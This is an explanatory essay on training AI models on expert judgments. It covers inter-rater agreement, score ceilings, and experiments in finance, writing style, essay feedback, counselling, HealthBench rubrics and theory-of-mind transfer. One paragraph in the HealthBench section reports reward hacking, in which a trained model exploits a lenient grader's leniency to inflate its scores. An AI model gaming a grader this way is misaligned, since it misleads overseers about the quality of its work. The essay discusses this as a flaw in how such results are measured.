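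In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to rate how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was, which is also a broad judgment. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41.

| Study | Experts | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Number per reply not published | Over 1,800 replies, desirable or not | 71–77% raw |
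| Hisada and colleagues | 2 per conversation | 911 criteria, met or not | 75.6% raw, kappa 0.51 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186, usually 2 per case | 29,511 cases, met or not | 77.5% unanimous, kappa about 0.37 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6, with 3 per conversation | 90 conversations on 5 points, 4 categories | 74.7% unanimous, alpha 0.77 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 | 488 ratings of concerning behaviour | Correlation 0.41, ICC 0.31 |
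| Jafari and colleagues | 3 | 360 replies on 8 qualities | ICC 0.09–0.30 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 3 | 200 conversations on 21 qualities | Weighted kappa 0.11–0.84, median 0.58 |

The rows use different statistics, so small differences between them mean little. All seven studies concern health or emotional support, so agreement among teachers, editors or lawyers could be quite different.

### What disagreement does to the attainable score

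Suppose that every reply has a correct verdict, which is also the experts' consensus, and that each expert gives it with probability a. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two experts agree 74% of the time, each is correct about 85% of the time. A model that always gave the correct verdict would therefore match a single expert only about 85% of the time. OpenAI's full range of 71–77% agreement gives a ceiling of 82–87%.

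The ceiling on a model's agreement with experts rises with the number of experts behind each answer. Under the same assumptions, a perfect model would match a single expert 85% of the time, the majority verdict of three experts 94% of the time, and that of five experts 97% of the time. Two experts agree with each other 74% of the time, so a model that matched a single expert that often could still improve by 11 points.

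The share of the gap that training closes depends on the maximum used to measure it. If training raises a model's match with a single expert from 60% to 80%, it closes half of the gap to 100%, but 80% of the gap to the attainable 85%.

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible verdicts, that all experts are equally accurate, that every reply is equally hard to judge and that experts make mistakes independently. Assuming equal difficulty is plainly unrealistic. If 48% of replies were so clear that all experts agreed, and experts split evenly on the other 52%, two experts would still agree 74% of the time (48% plus half of 52%). But no model could match a single expert on more than 74% of replies, because it could do no better than a coin toss on the disputed ones. An agreement rate of 74% is therefore consistent with a ceiling for models anywhere from 74% to 85%, depending on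 how disagreement is spread across replies.

When experts share a mistake, their agreement overstates their accuracy. Two physicians who learned the same outdated rule, for example, will agree on the same wrong answer. A model that copied their consensus would repeat the mistake and still score well when graded against their answers.

Researchers can also directly measure how well an expert matches the consensus. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged the same replies, and the researchers compared each physician's judgments with the verdict of the other two. A fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. Leaving the tested physician out of the reference is important because their own judgments would otherwise raise their score. In the Japanese study, the final verdicts matched the two physicians with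 F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.90, close to the 0.86 that the formula predicts. But those verdicts came from the same two physicians' judgments. A high score was almost guaranteed, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the final answer has to match one of them.

### Errors, missing information and schools of thought

The 85% ceiling also rests on the assumption that each reply has a correct verdict. Suppose that experts are split evenly between two schools of thought, which give the same verdict on 48% of replies and opposite verdicts on the rest. Two randomly chosen experts would again agree 74% of the time. A model that followed one school would match that school's members every time and the other school's members 48% of the time, an average of 74%. Recruiting more experts would not raise that average, because the two schools have no shared verdict on the disputed replies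 for the model to learn.

The psychiatrists' disagreements look more like consistent differences in judgment than random error. One psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews with Jafari and colleagues, one said she first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third about whether the reply would suit the user's culture. The study included only three psychiatrists, so it can show that such differences exist but not how common they are.

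Experts disagreed most where a bad reply could do the most damage. Their ratings of replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts differed from the group's average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

HealthBench has less evidence of fixed camps among physicians. Some were stricter than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. There could still be camps that differ only on particular kinds of case, but they would be hard to detect because 94% of cases had exactly two graders.

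Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The physicians partly shared the model's problem of having to guess at facts nobody had supplied. A model trained on such cases should learn to ask for those facts rather than copy a guess. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

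Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual experts are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice. Asking experts to repeat a sample of their ratings would help to separate inconsistency from real differences of opinion, since an expert who gives the same ratings twice but disagrees with a colleague probably holds a stable view.

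### Averaging, choosing or representing

Averaging experts' ratings is the usual response to disagreement, and it works well against random error because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. In the psychiatrists' study, the overall ICC was 0.27 for a single rater and 0.53 for the average of all three.

Averaging expert ratings works badly when the experts hold different principles. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another gives a 2, the average is 3, which neither would have given. In preference training, if half of the experts prefer reply A and half prefer reply C, a reward model minimises its loss by scoring the two replies equally. It then learns nothing about the disputed point, and an irrelevant feature such as length may determine which reply scores higher.

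Pooling experts' rubrics can produce contradictions. In a HealthBench conversation about postnatal depression, Hisada and colleagues found two criteria that the same advice could meet. One deducted 10 points for suggesting that the user split or skip doses without first consulting her psychiatrist, while the other added 7 points for suggesting that she do this when she felt tired.

A developer can instead choose one school of thought, which makes the training consistent and gives the developer a clear principle to publish. This suits a service with a narrow purpose, such as a crisis line, where a safety-first approach is easy to defend. It is harder to defend for a general chatbot, which may not be able to distinguish a curious user from one in danger. Making experts discuss their differences until they agree can also amount to choosing a school, without anyone saying so. Jafari and colleagues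 warn that long calibration sessions may measure conformity instead of professional judgment.

The third option is to keep the disagreement in the training data. Experts state their approach before they start, and developers store each rating with the approach behind it. Jury learning, one technique for using such data, trains a model to predict how individual raters would judge a reply and lets the developer decide whose views to count. When the model predicts disagreement, the system can also act more cautiously or refer the conversation to a person. Keeping the disagreement requires more ratings per reply, and someone still has to choose, because the chatbot can send only one reply. Sometimes one reply can satisfy everyone. A warm message that recommends professional help and briefly mentions that the writer is an AI might have pleased both of the psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries.

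### Whether experts speak for the people concerned

Experts may agree with one another and still misread the person who wrote the message. Several questions in Kumar and colleagues' study asked how far a reply would make someone feel understood, accepted or cared for. The raters did not include the person who had shared the problem, who was the best authority on that. One of the psychiatrists described the same difficulty to Jafari and colleagues: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

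Patients, carers and peer supporters may also want different things from a chatbot. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the median agreement between lay raters and experts was 0.33, compared with 0.58 among the experts, and the lay raters were more generous. The lay raters may have missed faults that training teaches people to notice, or the experts may have marked down replies that ordinary people find comforting.

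Expertise can also be local, so a physician in one country can write criteria that penalise good advice in another. When the Japanese team replaced foreign emergency numbers, medicines and guidelines in HealthBench's rubrics and made other corrections, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria. Regrading the same replies without changing the criteria altered 7.3% of verdicts.

The main reply to this objection is that people can't always tell what will help them. One psychiatrist pointed out that a reassuring message may feel supportive but delay treatment for years. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulations, risk was highest when normally supportive behaviour, such as validation, reinforced the simulated user's condition. Someone with a delusion might well give the highest rating to the reply that confirms it.

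This is a good argument for giving clinicians authority over the risk of harm, but clinicians have no special knowledge of what a particular user meant or how a reply felt to her. Developers can ask the people concerned about those things and leave the clinical questions to clinicians. Spring Health did some of this when it wrote the VERA-MH rubric, by consulting people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or mental illness, but only clinicians provided the ratings used to test the rubric. Adding raters from other groups would probably lower the agreement figures, because they would bring views that a panel of clinicians leaves out.

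## Experiments inside the trained domain

The main reason to train on experts' decisions, instead of asking them to write better prompts, is that experts know more than they can put into words. An experienced investor may see at once which of two news stories matters but struggle to state the rule she used. This is usually called tacit knowledge. Her decisions reflect all of her judgment, including the part she can't express in a prompt, so a model that learns from enough of them should do better than one that works from her instructions.

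A clean test of this argument would use two copies of one model. One copy would get the best prompt that experts can write, the other would train on the experts' decisions, and experts would judge both on new cases. If the prompted copy did as well, it would show that the experts could put their knowledge into words after all. Most experiments also change something else, such as the model, the grader or the source of the training data.

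### Sorting documents at an investment firm

*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bridgewater, a hedge fund, trained a model to pick out what its investors should read. The firm worked with Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that sells a model-training service called Tinker.

The experiments used six tasks. Three concern relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. The other three concern boilerplate, the standard text that documents and emails repeat, and mostly involve finding where it begins or ends. Accuracy is the share of documents on which a model gave the same answer as Bridgewater's investors.

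Su and colleagues illustrate the relevance tasks with two headlines. The investors judged that "Trump insists Greenland is his" was irrelevant to US markets and that a headline about Trump's threat of new tariffs on China was relevant, although both involve geopolitics and finance. This pair can't be one of the harder cases, since the second headline also includes the news that US stocks fell sharply.

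The researchers first tested five leading general models with a prompt that only stated the task, then with one that the firm's experts wrote.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | 5 March | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT 5.5 | 23 April | 48.5% | 78.2% |
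| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 45.6% | 78.0% |

Bridgewater then trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, on the same tasks. It reached 84.7% accuracy, 6.5 points above the best prompted model, and made 29.8% fewer mistakes. It also cost 13.8 times less to run. The investors had said they would need at least 80% accuracy to trust such a system in their daily work, and only the trained model achieved that.

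The expert prompts added between 24 and 32 points, far more than the 6.5 points that separate the trained model from the best prompted one. This suggests the investors could put most of what the models were missing into words. For example, they suggested replacing the choice between relevant and irrelevant with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's stock market listing is financial news, but it is of little interest to a firm that invests on broad economic trends. The plain prompt gave no indication of this, so much of the initial gap came from missing information rather than a lack of skill.

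Tacit knowledge might explain the last 6.5 points. Automatic methods for improving the prompt gave no further gain, which suggests that prompting had reached its limit. But the comparison is between a trained Qwen and a prompted GPT, so the model differs as well as the method. Averaging over six tasks also hides which tasks produced the gain. Finding the start of an email's legal disclaimer takes much less judgment than deciding what an investor will find interesting, and the tacit-knowledge argument applies mainly to the second.

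### Labels and training recipe

Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose workers were not investors. Models trained on these labels performed poorly, and when the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found many of the labels were wrong.

Having investors relabel everything would have cost too much, so the team used a model to find the doubtful cases. They trained it on the vendors' labels and then tested it on the same documents. A model should do well on examples it has already seen, so where it disagreed with a label, either the case was difficult or the label was wrong. The team sent those documents to investors.

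This catches scattered errors better than consistent ones. If the vendors' workers marked every small listing as relevant, the model would learn to do the same, its labels would match theirs, and those documents would never be flagged for the investors. The final test used separate documents, so any such errors left in the training data should have lowered the trained model's score.

The training method was reinforcement learning, starting with GRPO. This produced a large improvement but left the model below 80%. The team then made three changes:

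- **Order of tasks.** Each update to the model used examples from a single task, and the six tasks took turns. This improved accuracy by 12.1% over mixing all the tasks in every update.
- **Limits on single words.** Reinforcement learning often reuses answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote, so it gives each token a weight to correct for the difference. The team used a method called CISPO, which caps these weights so that a few tokens cannot dominate, with different caps for increases and decreases. This improved accuracy by 10.1% over the original loss.
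- **A moving teacher.** Training penalised the model for drifting away from a teacher, which was an earlier copy of itself. Every 20 steps the current version became the new teacher, but only if its accuracy on a validation set had reached a new high. This was 3.1% better than keeping the base model as the teacher throughout.

These gains can't be added together, because each compares one choice with a different alternative. But they show how much the result depended on engineering. Even if the first two are relative improvements, they would amount to roughly 9 and 8 points at this level of accuracy, more than the trained model's lead over the best prompt. With the same labels but a worse training recipe, Bridgewater might have concluded that prompting was better.

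The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison is not independent and that both companies have an interest in selling their products. Bridgewater's own investors also supplied the answer key. That is a sensible standard for a tool those investors will use, but a high score only shows that a model shares the firm's taste, not that the documents it chooses lead to better investments. Su and colleagues report no agreement rate among the investors, so it is unclear how far 84.7% is from the highest score a model could reach. If the investors agree with one another about as often as the physicians in HealthBench do, the trained model may have little room to improve.

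### Writing in an author's style

Literary style is a good test of tacit knowledge because readers can often recognise an author's voice without being able to describe it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors in up to 450 words. Language models received the same assignment.

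The experiment had two conditions. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human writers, plus a few examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one for style and for quality. The 28 writers were the expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated people were the general readers.

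| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Experts, style | Experts, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which make these differences look larger. Each ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. Because readers had to pick one of the two, the second number is the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The experts' odds ratio of 8.16 for style therefore corresponds to odds of about 2.9 to 1, or a 74% chance of choosing the AI excerpt. The table's percentages for prompted models come from the same conversion of the paper's odds ratios.

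This experiment is closer to the clean test than Bridgewater's because ChatGPT appears in both conditions and the experts judged blind. Training worked after instructions and examples had failed. However, the experts preferred the fine-tuned model's quality by a fairly narrow margin, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. The human standard was also a skilled imitator, not the author herself.

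Fine-tuning on novels may simply remove the recognisable, clichéd style that general post-training gives chatbots, which would explain these results as well as tacit knowledge does. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Expert readers tended to like prompted excerpts less the more they looked like AI writing, and fine-tuning greatly weakened this link.

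The results for different amounts of training text support the same conclusion. Imitations were no better for authors with more published work, although one might expect them to be if the model were gradually absorbing each writer's unspoken judgment. Even the smallest collections may have been large enough for that, but the result also fits a model that could already write in these styles and only needed training to move it away from its usual voice. *What the gap is and how its closing is measured* calls such an ability an unused skill.

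General readers' votes would have been poor training data for this task. On quality, general readers preferred the prompted models' excerpts to the human ones, while the experts chose the human excerpts almost three times as often. General readers also hardly agreed with each other about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 among the experts. Training on their votes would have rewarded the writing that experts liked less, much as Bridgewater's first models learned errors from the vendors' labels.

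*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. After the writers learned from the researchers which texts they had preferred, many came to see the value of writing in the writer's process and intention rather than in the finished text.

### Judging feedback on school essays

Some expert judgments are easy to write down. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) trained small models to choose the better of two comments on a pupil's essay. The models judge whether a comment refers to the essay's content (specificity), helps the pupil improve the essay (helpfulness) and matches the marking scheme (validity).

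Three English teachers picked the better comment in 150 pairs for each quality. The researchers compared the teachers' choices with those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in three conditions: without fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on generic data, and after fine-tuning on data about feedback. The generic data consisted of ordinary human preferences between chatbot replies for two of the qualities and general reasoning about texts for the third. Fine-tuning on generic data serves much the same purpose as a compute-matched baseline, because it separates the effect of the data from the effect of training itself.

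| Judge | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, no fine-tuning | 0.404 | 0.262 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3B, generic data | 0.644 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Llama 3B, feedback data | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| GPT-5.1, best prompt | 0.751 | 0.615 | 0.682 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.783 | 0.597 | 0.653 |

Each number is the share of pairs on which a judge agreed with the teachers. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the untrained model's 0.404 and 0.262 are worse than chance. Its F1 score for helpfulness was zero, which suggests it gave nearly the same answer every time. The untrained model is therefore a poor baseline for measuring progress. The gain from generic data to feedback data, 16 to 21 points, is more informative.

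With 150 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 8 points. The trained judge's small lead over Gemini on specificity could be due to chance, but its lead of about 25 points over GPT-5.1 on helpfulness is too large to be.

Little of the training data came from teachers, however. GPT-4o produced the 41,000 examples for specificity, and GPT-4 had written the data for validity. The helpfulness data did include human judgments, such as which suggestions university students accepted when revising their essays. It also included 45 human-written comments, but the researchers had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one and treated the rewrite as better. The experiment therefore shows the value of data that fits the task, but is much weaker evidence about the value of expertise.

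The specificity result even goes against the tacit-knowledge argument. To create the training data, Chu and colleagues had GPT-4o find the essay passages that each comment quoted, then calculated what share of the comment referred to the essay and what share of the essay the comment covered. This procedure agreed with human judgments 89.2% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the trained judge, which the researchers preferred because it was cheaper to run. GPT-4o, an older general model, did better with instructions than the trained judge did once someone had defined "specific" as two quantities that a model could count.

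The trained judge's ratings helped with revising essays but made little difference when training a model to mark them. Small language models, standing in for pupils, revised 300 essays using comments that the judge had rated high or low. Teachers preferred the essays revised with the high-rated comments 70.3% of the time. But when the researchers used high-rated comments to help train Qwen3-8B to mark essays, its agreement with human markers was 0.692, compared with 0.689 for a version trained on marks alone.

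### Replying to people in distress

Counselling depends heavily on human context. In *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn to interpret that context from counsellors' replies. They fine-tuned two Chinese models, Huozi3.5 and the smaller GLM-4-9B, on 104,897 replies from real sessions between 68 counsellors and 4,063 clients of a psychological service. They called the resulting models YuanChat.

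The models learned from rewritten versions of the counsellors' replies. Two language models labelled each reply by its purpose and technique, and the team kept only the replies on which they agreed. Another model then rewrote each of these to fit its labels more closely. Two experienced professionals checked 216 of the rewritten replies and found nearly all of them realistic, but only 59% met the standard for appropriate empathy.

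Eight clinical professionals rated replies to 70 moments from sessions not used in training. For each moment, they scored unlabelled replies from the original counsellor and six models on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Quality | Huozi3.5, before and after | GLM-4-9B, before and after | Counsellors | CharacterGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic attunement | 0.33 → 1.28 | 0.97 → 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.52 |
| Choice of support strategy | 1.07 → 1.39 | 0.91 → 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
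| Perceived helpfulness | 1.23 → 1.26 | 0.85 → 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| Safety and boundaries | 1.45 → 1.69 | 1.43 → 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.72 |

Fine-tuning closed 119% of the gap in empathic attunement for Huozi3.5, which had started from an unusually low score. The same data closed only 33% of the gap for GLM-4-9B, which began close to the counsellors. GLM-4-9B improved much more on the other three qualities, closing 65% to 88% of the gap. How much the training helped therefore depended a good deal on what each model was already bad at.

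Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the trained Huozi3.5 and the counsellors on any quality. This doesn't show that they are equal, and the counsellors' replies were at some disadvantage. Most came from audio recordings, so the experts read an automatic transcript of a single spoken turn, and a remark that works well in conversation can seem weak in writing. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another, with alphas between 0.43 and 0.55.

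CharacterGLM, a 6-billion-parameter model designed for playing characters in conversation, scored highest on all four qualities, although it had not been trained on any of this counselling data. This suggests that a model could learn what the experts were rewarding from other training.

Learning to sound empathetic is also different from learning to work out what someone feels. Five licensed counsellors wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about what a person in a described situation was thinking, feeling or intending. Fine-tuning raised Huozi3.5 from 144 correct answers to 146 and GLM-4-9B from 116 to 126. Either gain could be due to chance, and Huozi3.5 barely improved even though its rating for empathic attunement nearly quadrupled.

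Adding examples to the prompt helped more with this kind of reasoning. For each new message, the researchers retrieved the three most similar moments from other counselling sessions and put them in the prompt, along with labels for the person's emotion and a suitable strategy. The trained Huozi3.5's score on the 200 questions rose from 73% to 84%. When the researchers kept the labels but replaced the retrieved examples with generic ones, the score fell to 74%.

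The same prompts largely made up for the lack of training. Counselling students rated GPT-4's empathy at 0.76 with an ordinary prompt and 0.86 with the retrieved examples, the same score as the trained Huozi3.5 with an ordinary prompt. For helpfulness, GPT-4 rose from 0.55 to 0.75, while the trained model scored 0.62. GPT-4 relied on emotion labels from a trained YuanChat model as well as the counsellors' examples. Still, a 2023 model with well-chosen examples performed about as well as the trained model, which is hard to explain if models could only acquire the counsellors' skill through training.

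### Answering health questions

Medical experiments can compare several forms of expert guidance on one model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. Most versions used reinforcement learning, and these differed only in how a grader determined the reward.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
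|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader gives a mark after comparing the reply with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with physicians' rubrics produced a score 14.4 points higher than training to imitate expert answers, and 10.9 points higher than training on grades given without a rubric. Most of that advantage comes from having some rubric or reference answer, whoever wrote it. Physicians' rubrics beat rubrics that a model wrote without help by only 2.8 points, and did slightly worse than rubrics that a model derived from a reference answer.

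Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, because reference answers improved the machine-written rubrics by 3.9 points. But when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, the trained model scored 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. *Compute as Teacher* reports a similar result for two of its three models.

Differences this small are hard to interpret. Two of the paper's comparisons appear to include the same configuration, with machine-written rubrics and reference answers, but it scored 35.9% in one and 37.2% in the other. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) is better designed for measuring small differences. It trains four sizes of Qwen3 on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and averages the results over five runs with different random seeds.

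In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the test, so a model that learned to exploit its leniency would have scored well on both. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this happen with the same grader and a closely related model, and found a weaker version of the pattern when they repeated their analysis on HealthBench. Some of the 10.9-point gain may therefore come from the grader's leniency rather than from better answers.

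Two results suggest that not all of the gain from training with rubrics is due to lenient grading. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on science questions with rubrics and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice exam. It scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on marks given without a rubric, and a lenient grader cannot raise scores on questions with fixed answers. *MetaRubric* adds a check that the reply contains the information a criterion requires. Training with this check gave better results than training with fixed rubrics on medical tasks, both with and without images.

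Physicians may contribute most by anticipating mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the machine-written criteria about errors to avoid, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a model has difficulty predicting which errors will be common or serious, and that writing useful criteria about them takes clinical experience. They did not separately test physicians' criteria about errors.

### Whether the next general model will close the gap

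Training a specialist model is a poor investment if the next general model will do the job unaided. At first sight, Bridgewater's results give little reason to expect that it will. With expert prompts, Claude improved by 0.8 points between February and late May, and GPT by 2.4 points between March and late April. With plain prompts, the newest model had the lowest score of the five.

Two models from each company are too few to establish a trend. If Claude kept improving at that rate, it would need about two and a half years to reach 84.7%. At GPT's rate, it would take about 19 weeks, so a general model would have caught up in early September 2026. The table cannot show whether this happened, because all five models predate that month's releases, which include GPT-6 Astra.

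The plain-prompt scores are more informative because they show a kind of gap that more capable models would still have. A model cannot know that a particular firm ignores small stock market listings unless somebody supplies that fact. The Decoder makes a similar point about companies' private data, which the large AI developers have not absorbed and which companies have good reason not to share.

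General progress helps far more when the relevant knowledge is public. On the Chinese test of mock politeness, GPT-6 Astra scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o without any specialist training. In the counselling and essay experiments, general models that received good examples or a clear procedure matched or beat the specialists. Most of the general models that lost to specialists are now old. The prompted models in the writing experiment date from 2024, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025.

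Specialist models may still have advantages that these tests miss. *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which a counselling chatbot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did over 28 days. The two products differ in more than their training, so training may not explain the whole difference.

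Developers can also build a specialist on top of a newer general model rather than compete with it. When a better open model appears, Bridgewater could train it on the same investor labels. The useful comparison is then between the new model with an expert prompt and the same model after training. If the prompted model performs nearly as well, the remaining reason to train is mostly lower cost, which was a large part of the benefit at Bridgewater.

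## Experiments on whether social understanding transfers

Training on investors' decisions improved Bridgewater's model on new documents of the kinds it had already seen. That result doesn't show whether a model can learn to understand people in general and apply that understanding across different tasks. Most experiments on this question use tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Psychologists introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability.

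### A false-belief story

In the best-known test, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she returns? She will look in the basket, because she doesn't know the marble was moved. Children usually begin to answer such questions correctly at about age four.

Harder versions put one belief inside another. "Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is a second-order one. Hi-ToM, a dataset of computer-generated stories, goes up to fourth-order questions, such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

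False-belief questions are meant to test the kind of inference a chatbot needs to notice that a user's question rests on a mistaken belief. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model made the inference.

### How a model can pass without tracking beliefs

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) checked eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts and found them in four. They had a language model suggest simple rules that might predict the answers, turned each rule into a short program and ran it on held-out questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the answer.

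| Dataset | Shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the place where the object was when the outermost character in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only room in the story or, for questions about containers, the last container mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows something if their name appears in the extract, and reject any option containing "does not provide" | 86% of the questions these rules cover |
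| ToMi | Name the last container if the question says "really" or "now", and the first if it says "beginning" | 75% |

Applying these rules requires no understanding of what a character believes, yet on these datasets they beat GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, by more than 10%.

Models may also recognise the type of story. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested Claude, GPT-5, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1, which all write out their reasoning before they answer. All four got full marks on first-order Sally–Anne stories, and only Grok 3 mini made errors on the second-order ones.

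The researchers then wrote new stories with small changes that alter the correct answer. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude labeled this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But if the flower is on the suitcase rather than inside it, Adu will see it as soon as he walks in. All four models scored zero on both versions of this change. De Haan and colleagues attribute the failures to an inability to picture the scene, not to pattern-matching, but the scores are consistent with either explanation. Newer models might do better.

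### Two hypotheses about what training does

There are two main explanations for why training might raise a model's score on such tests. The skill hypothesis is that the model can already reason about other minds, and training makes it do so more reliably. The dataset-habit hypothesis is that training teaches the model rules that fit one collection of stories.

The two hypotheses predict different results on unfamiliar tests. A general skill should raise scores on other people's stories in a different format, and questions with more nested beliefs should remain harder than those with fewer. Habits should help only where the same patterns recur, and they could lower scores elsewhere.

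De Haan and colleagues' results give the skill hypothesis some support. With Claude's reasoning switched off, they told it that Jake had put toys in a shoe box and labelled it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When they asked "Why?", it corrected itself, so it had the ability but hadn't used it. Across the 14 altered items, Claude averaged 0.50 out of 1 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. However, the comparison covers few items and doesn't show what training on social questions would add.

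### Gains that stayed in the training dataset

Sarangi and Salam tested this transfer directly in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (July 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on each possible combination of the Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM datasets, with 900 training questions from each dataset. Training rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

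Scores on the training datasets rose sharply. Compared with the original model when it was told to reason step by step, training on a single dataset raised accuracy:

- from 27.0% to 91.5% on FANToM
- from 44.4% to 82.9% on Hi-ToM
- from 57.5% to 85.1% on ExploreToM.

The gains did not carry over to OpenToM, a dataset of longer stories that the researchers had kept out of training. The original model scored 59.2% there, and the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. With about 600 test questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so even the best version may not have improved.

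Changing the form of the question removed the benefit of training. FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave. The model was trained on questions about whether a particular person held a false belief, and it scored 91.5% on questions of that kind. When it had to list everyone who knew a fact in the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% before training. A model that kept track of who had heard what should have been able to answer both kinds of question.

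Training on one dataset could also lower scores on another. The model trained only on ExploreToM scored 14.5% on FANToM, down from 27.0%. As training continued, accuracy kept rising on the training datasets but stayed flat or sometimes fell on the unseen ones.

The Hi-ToM results are the clearest sign that the model learned a pattern specific to the dataset. Before training, accuracy fell from 65.8% on first-order questions to 34.2% on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it rose with each order, from 73.3% on the first to 94.2% on the fourth, which the model had never seen. Reasoning about nested beliefs should get harder with depth, but Zhong and colleagues' shortcut works better on deeper questions, with 99% accuracy on the third and fourth orders.

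Training on fourth-order questions alone made the model worse at the simplest ones. Its first-order accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.0%.

### Gains that reached another dataset

Three months earlier, Lu, Zhang and colleagues had reported much more encouraging results in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025). They trained five versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 Hi-ToM-style questions and 1,200 from ExploreToM. They trained each version with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers alone.

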